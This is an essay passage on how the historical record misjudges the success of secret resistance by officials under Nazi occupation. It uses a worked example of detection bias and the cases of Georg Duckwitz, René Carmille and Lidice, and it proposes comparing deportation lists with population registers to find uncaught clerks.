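### Successes that nobody recorded

Police and courts write reports about the resisters they catch, but an undetected success usually leaves no record. Suppose clerks in different offices commit 100 secret acts, of which 60 succeed undetected and the authorities expose the other 40. If historians later learn about all 40 exposed acts but only one in ten of the hidden ones, they will know of 46 acts, six of them successful. The success rate will appear to be 13 per cent instead of 60.

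Some hidden successes become known because the regime falls while the people involved are still alive. In September 1943 Georg Duckwitz, an official at the German legation in Copenhagen, secretly told Danish politicians that the Germans were about to deport Denmark's Jews. The politicians passed on the warning, and about 7,200 Jews escaped by boat to Sweden, most of them within weeks. The Germans never punished Duckwitz. He would have had strong reason to keep silent if Germany had won, but it lost, and he later became West Germany's ambassador to Denmark.

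The record can also overstate success. Participants and their admirers may exaggerate what was achieved, as admirers probably did for René Carmille, the French statistician who delayed a census of Jews. A regime may also kill a resister and destroy the file, leaving no trace of the failure. The size of the bias therefore varies by setting, and no single correction will remove it.

Severe responses are also better documented than mild ones. Histories of the occupation describe Lidice, but they rarely mention an inspector who found a false entry, corrected it and took no further action. Someone who estimated the usual backlash from famous cases would overestimate it, perhaps by a wide margin, and might underestimate the tightening of controls, because histories seldom mention a new form or a second signature.

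Better estimates would need a full set of cases, including resistance that nobody noticed at the time. The survey of doctors did this by asking a random sample. For a fallen regime, historians could compare all the deportation lists from a region with the population register and the names of survivors. They could count the families that each clerk left off and check whether inspections became more frequent after a discovery. Some omissions would be ordinary mistakes, but the comparison would include the clerks whom nobody caught.
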